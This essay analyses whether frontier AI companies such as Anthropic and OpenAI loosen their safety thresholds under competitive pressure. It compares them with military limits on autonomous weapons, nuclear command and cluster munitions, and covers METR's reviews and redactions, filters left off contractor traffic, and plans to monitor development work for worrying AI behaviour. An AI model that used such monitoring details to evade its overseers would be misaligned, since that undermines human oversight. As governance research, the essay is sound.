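METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year of baseline progress takes 185 days, compared with 182.5 days at a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. METR's later analysis of combined benchmark scores found that the rate had risen by a factor of about 1.9, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as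 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed at that point. The public wording was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the call was. By the autumn, opinion was moving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

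Before Anthropic clarified its threshold in April, readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but even if staff greatly exaggerated, the real figure would be above two. Anthropic would therefore probably have met the threshold earlier under the productivity reading. The company published the change and said it had always meant the other reading, so it did not reinterpret the threshold covertly, but it did choose the meaning that was harder to satisfy.

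Declaring the threshold met based on expectations was more cautious than waiting for benchmark results. Benchmarks lag behind the research that produces a model, so waiting for them may mean acting too late. But the decision is harder to check, because Anthropic did not reveal which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Two days later, Zinner found no announcement outside the share filing. The filing's main readers included investors, who could take faster progress as good news.

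The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record its critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic alignment tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic intends to publish a framework on the speed of research. Publication would come about nine weeks after the company met the threshold.

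Less than nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. No one can tell whether the old text would have required a pause in November, because Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels.

### How much outside reviewers can see

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions.

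Anthropic controlled what METR could publish in two 2026 reports, and redacted one of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a review done in October, relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the text but removed nothing. For the larger study of acceleration, METR had 11 weeks of access to unreleased models' scores, to training data and to staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

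That reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred. But METR itself says readers have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The trust's new power to request outside reviews could have added a check independent of the company's management. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power when the August report appeared.

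The same report disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Comparing policy texts would not have revealed this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the total, which is about 400,000 chats a day. Anthropic failed to apply the rule fully from the time it deployed its first models with these safeguards, rather than drifting away from it gradually. The public learned of the failure because the company had begun publishing risk reports, a requirement introduced in version 3.0.

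### Scores and trackers across companies

The widest evidence on compliance concerns an older set of promises, the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as testing, security and reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was just over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

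A company that scored zero on securing its model weights may have kept its precautions secret, which is sometimes sensible, so the study measures visible compliance better than actual conduct. The commitments were often too vague to determine what counted as keeping them, and the government created no mechanism for monitoring them.

The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership may encourage companies to keep their promises. But all six had also signed in the first round and are large or well-funded, so they had more time and money than many of the others.

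Later trackers look for changes in policies. ConductAtlas (2026) automatically compares saved copies of companies' web pages. In August it detected an edit to an OpenAI governance page that swapped one featured article for another. Software like this makes it harder for companies to delete text unnoticed, but a person still has to tell substantive changes from new links. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the company's former goals with their original wording and dates. One goal was to find more ways around its own biological weapons filters than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported on 19 October 2026 that it had completed the goal on 6 October. Readers can compare the result with the original target, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

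California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI respond to these rules partly with documents separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Frontier Governance Framework covers the parts of its approach relevant to these rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company could therefore loosen those extra practices without necessarily breaking any of these laws.

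### Were the early thresholds only drafts?

Critics accuse the companies of loosening their limits as their models approach them. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he credited it with admitting this openly, which he thought better than silently breaking the commitments later. Other critics object that the early policy read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would stop only if its rivals did too, if that was what it meant.

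Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy as a "living document". In 2023 its models did little more than chat, and it deliberately left the safeguards for distant levels vague. This is a good defence of revising thresholds, because nobody could have written a reliable test in 2023 for an AI agent of 2026, and holding a company to a bad test would not make anyone safer.

It is a weaker defence of dropping the pause, because the pause did not depend on predicting what models would do. The pause was meant for the case in which safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic dropped it partly because it feared they would. The better argument is that one company's pause achieves little while its competitors continue, though that was also true in 2023. What had changed, by Anthropic's account, was its hope that thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together. People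 who relied on the promise to pause could reasonably complain that they had not known it depended on that hope.

If companies revised their limits only because they had learned more, the changes should not consistently favour the companies. The record is mixed. Anthropic took on more duties to report and to allow outside review of its work, but reduced its duty to stop. OpenAI's 2025 text gave it more discretion over releases, but in 2026 the company paused training and shelved a model. To show that a new threshold is not simply easier to meet, a company could test its next few models against both the old and new versions and publish both results.

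## Whether the military record predicts what AI companies will do

Outsiders usually learn that an army has loosened a limit because someone dies or an insider talks to a reporter. Limits that hold get little coverage, so a record drawn from inquiries and press reports probably contains too many failures. Adding two American limits from outside the debate on autonomous weapons makes the sample less lopsided. The limit on nuclear weapons has held so far, but the Pentagon dropped its limit on cluster munitions 13 months before it was due to take effect.

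### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries, in remarks archived by the American Presidency Project. He also said that neither country had been about to hand that control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement therefore required the two leaders to give up almost nothing at the time.

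Congress put the principle into the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. The text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures human control. That overstates its effect, because the section states a policy but does not prohibit anything. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would add an outright ban, which the Arms Control Association says members of both parties have sought since 2023.

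Even a law as weak as Section 1638 is harder to undo than a presidential memorandum, because a president cannot rescind it alone. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes an October 2024 memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, issued as Biden reaffirmed that a human should stay in the loop for nuclear decisions. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, and the White House text that replaced it does not mention nuclear weapons.

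The limit applies more to the decision than to the information behind it. Section 1638 also endorses careful use of AI in early-warning networks and planning, and the Senate committee left out a proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. *Machine Failing* recounts that in 1979, training data in American missile-warning computers helped produce a false report of a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. A future president who relied on AI to interpret such warnings would still make the decision but might have very little to check them against, so the human review could become nominal without anyone breaking the pledge.

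### The limit on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure* reported that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had signed a memo requiring more than 99% of the bomblets to detonate in any cluster munition used after 2018. Human Rights Watch put the failure rate in recent conflicts as high as 16%, according to Verdict's *Cluster Munitions* (2017).

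Gates's rule set a numerical limit and a deadline, and it allowed no waivers. The Congressional Research Service called it "unwaiverable", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*. But the Pentagon could still replace the rule, and on 30 November 2017 Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a new policy that postponed the ban indefinitely, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017). The new policy let commanders use the older weapons, which the Pentagon would keep until it had more reliable ones. Shanahan argued that the United States must not lose its advantage over potential adversaries.

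Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in CSBA's *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the change as a stopgap. He argued that keeping the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap" while Russia and others fielded new weapons. The new policy also kept the 1% standard for future purchases. But the Pentagon had had nine years to find replacements. Officials who set a distant deadline can take credit for the limit and leave the work of meeting it to their successors.

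### The cases side by side

| Limit | Who wrote and enforced it | Pressure against it | Form of drift | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crews should not use automatic mode (1984) | US Army | Fast ballistic missiles, and inflated success figures from 1991 | Unclear; official guidance had reversed by 2002 | Friendly-fire incidents in 2003 | The Air Force restricted Patriot |
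| Patriot needs Air Force permission to fire (2003) | US Air Force, over the Army | Missiles that arrive before permission does | None known | A researcher's account | Similar limits still in force in 2017 |
| Aegis captains approve each shot | US Navy | Fast missiles | None known | Interviews and accident inquiries | Mistaken shootdowns in 1988 and 2024, but captains still decide |
| LOCAAS stays out of service | Pentagon leaders | Little | None | No breach to expose | The Pentagon never fielded it |
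| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (2012) | Pentagon | Jamming in Ukraine, military rivalry | Open revision, partly looser and partly stricter | Published text | Trump ordered another update in 2026 |
| Britain has no fully autonomous weapons | Ministry of Defence | War in Ukraine, demand for autonomy | None shown; the pledge excluded almost nothing | Parliamentary inquiries | The ministry dropped its definition and kept the pledge |
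| China supports a ban on weapons with five traits | Chinese government | Little, because few armies want such weapons | None; narrow from the start | China's UN papers | A 2025 paper does not repeat the traits |
| Germany seeks a ban on autonomous weapons | Governing parties | No obvious emergency when they narrowed it | Open revision | Coalition agreements | Orders for loitering munitions |
| People decide on Ukrainian attacks | Ukrainian government | Jamming, shortage of soldiers | Lag | Interviews with makers and users | Reported tests of drones that select targets |
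| An analyst checks every Israeli target | Israeli military | Demand for targets | Nominal review in some units | Officers who spoke to journalists | A military panel investigated strikes |
| People control nuclear use | US government, with a policy statement in law | Little so far | None known | Official statements | A Senate draft would add a ban |
| Cluster munitions leave under 1% duds (2008) | Pentagon | Rivals' weapons, cost of replacement | Open revision | The 2017 memo | Old stocks remain usable |

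The British and Chinese pledges cannot help explain why limits hold, because they excluded so little that neither government needed to loosen them. The 2012 directive loosened some limits and tightened others. The other nine cases allow a rough test of the conditions that might lead to loosening.

| Limit | Outcome | Vague wording | Same author and judge | Speed or rivalry | Ability at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
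| Patriot's automatic mode | Loosened | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israeli target review | Loosened in some units | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ukrainian assurance | Loosened in effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster munitions | Loosened | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German pledge | Loosened | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Aegis captains' approval | Held | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air Force control of Patriot | Held | No | No | Little after the 2003 war | Yes |
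| LOCAAS | Held | No written rule | Yes | Little | Yes, in tests |
| Nuclear use | Held so far | Partly | Mostly | Little | Not publicly known |

Speed or rivalry best distinguishes the cases where a limit loosened from those where it held. It was strong in four of the five cases where the limit loosened and in only one of the four where it held, Aegis. The Navy may have kept that limit partly because it trained crews to doubt their equipment, and partly because Phalanx took the shots that left no time for a decision.

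Vague wording seems to affect how a limit ends more than whether it ends. The Army had to change its guidance to make Patriot's automatic mode the default, and the Pentagon needed a signed memo to keep its cluster munitions. Ukrainian officials didn't have to revise their vaguer limit, and could keep saying that people decide on attacks while the time between decision and impact grew.

In nearly every case, including most of those where the limit held, those bound by the limit judged their own compliance, so self-judgement cannot by itself explain why some limits held and others didn't. The one limit with an outside enforcer lasted at least 14 years, which is encouraging but is only one case. Secrecy doesn't explain the difference either, because outsiders know little about Aegis settings or nuclear procedures, and those limits appear to have held. Secrecy does delay the discovery of breaches,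 as it did in Gaza, so "held" sometimes means only that nobody has reported a breach.

Bode argues that an ability built into a weapon may eventually tempt someone to use it, even if official policy keeps an operator in charge. It can be hard to check whether this has happened. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces linked to Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack without human supervision. Its maker replied that an operator performs every mission, although the company had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. Aegis has had an automatic mode for decades, but the Navy seldom uses it. When the ability already exists, a limit on its use can be loosened more quickly and the change is harder to detect, but loosening is not inevitable.

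### How far a company resembles an army

AI companies, like armies, judge their own compliance and have rivals. Shanahan's argument about adversaries could, almost unchanged, justify the clause that lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI's and the Pentagon's rules also leave similar room for interpretation, since OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" certain risks and the Pentagon's tests must provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon.

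The timing can be similar too. The Pentagon and Anthropic both set limits that were easy to announce but hard to apply. The Pentagon dropped its limit on cluster munitions as the deadline approached. Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the same month it first applied the standard, and later abandoned its promise to pause when it feared safeguards would fall behind.

The best argument against the analogy is that a company can control its product more directly. An army has to get thousands of people to follow an order and cannot recall a shell after firing it, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once. The company can also learn how people use the model. *Machine Failing* attributes several military accidents partly to contractors who heard too little from the troops using their software. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software contributed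 to its failure to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough without restarting it for the error to matter.

A company that monitors its own service should notice such habits sooner. But Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off contractors' traffic for 11 months, so central control does not guarantee that anyone is watching. Central control also lets one bad setting affect many users. A company has no such control over a model that anyone can download or one that a military customer runs where the company cannot see it.

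Public records give a firmer reason to expect companies to behave differently. Anthropic's log of policy changes and METR's reviews, even with redactions, give outsiders more information than they have about Israel's review procedure. Congress now receives notice when the Pentagon waives its autonomy directive, but Basumallik and colleagues suggest that it also require an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected. A company would find it harder than an army to change a rule unnoticed, though it could perhaps misapply the rule just as easily.

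Companies also change their rules faster. The Army took 18 years to reverse its guidance on Patriot and the Pentagon took nine years to drop the cluster limit, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than three years. Fast progress makes rules obsolete sooner, but it also makes rewriting them routine. Hacker's scheme predicts open revision where formal change is easy, so companies will probably loosen more of their limits in public than armies do.

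A government can also overrule a company. The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's coercive actions against Anthropic unprecedented, and Trump's June memorandum is meant to stop suppliers from disabling models that personnel depend on. The government has also asked for tighter limits, as when it asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6. Under such pressure, a company may drop a limit it wanted to keep or hold back a model it wanted to sell, and neither would be much evidence of how well it polices itself.

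The military record is therefore better for predicting when companies will loosen their limits than how. They are most likely to loosen a limit when it starts to put them at a disadvantage and a rival is close, and they will probably rewrite the policy openly instead of ignoring it.

### Four predictions to the end of 2027

- The next time Anthropic or OpenAI announces that a model has met one of its danger thresholds for the first time, it will loosen a requirement attached to that threshold, either in the six months before the announcement or in the three months after. The prediction fails if the company applies every requirement as it stood six months before the announcement.
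- Neither company will stop developing its most capable models for more than three months because of its own safety policy while a major rival continues. One confirmed halt of that length would refute this.
- No company that supplies AI models for the Pentagon's classified work will publicly refuse or cut off a lawful use that the Pentagon wants. One documented refusal would refute this.
- Anthropic and OpenAI will weaken a larger share of their purely voluntary safety duties than of the duties that California, New York or EU law also imposes. To test this, readers who don't know which duties are legally required could compare the policies of December 2026 with those of December 2027. The prediction fails if the share is the same or larger among the legal duties.

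The prediction about military refusals is the most likely to hold, because the government has penalized refusal so heavily. The prediction about thresholds is only slightly more likely than not to hold, since OpenAI is already rewriting its framework and could make it stricter. If neither company announces a new threshold by the end of 2027, that prediction will remain untested.

Someone could make the first three predictions without knowing any military history, just by assuming that companies avoid expensive choices, so the predictions will lend the military comparison little support if they come true. The prediction about legal duties relies more on the military record, but on the part with the least evidence, the Air Force's control over Patriot.

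### What nine cases can support

Five of the nine limits faced pressure from speed or rivalry, and five of the nine were loosened. If that pressure had no effect, at least four of the pressured limits would still be among the loosened ones in 21 of the 126 possible arrangements, or one in six. Germany could be excluded because its parties mainly promised to seek a treaty, and the chance would then fall to one in 14. The pattern is weak evidence because it depends so much on one debatable case.

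Even these odds make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they ignore how the cases were chosen and labelled. Six of the nine cases are American, and two concern the same missile system. Anyone who labels the pressure as "strong" or "little" already knows how each case ended. Trying several conditions and keeping the one that fits best also makes a coincidental match more likely.

A few cases can reveal more if they include evidence of how decisions were made. *Machine Failing* examines only four, including the 2021 Kabul airlift, where it argues that better software development reduced the risks. It sets out what the record should show if each of three theories is right, such as who made the crucial choices and when. For AI companies, the equivalent would be internal documents showing whether staff loosened a threshold because they had learned more about the danger or because a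 competitor was about to release a model.

A fairer sample would include all the limits of this kind that the Pentagon adopted in a given period, listed before anyone checked what happened to them. Researchers could do the same for AI companies by tracking every promise in their archived 2023 policies, including those that nobody has had a reason to break.
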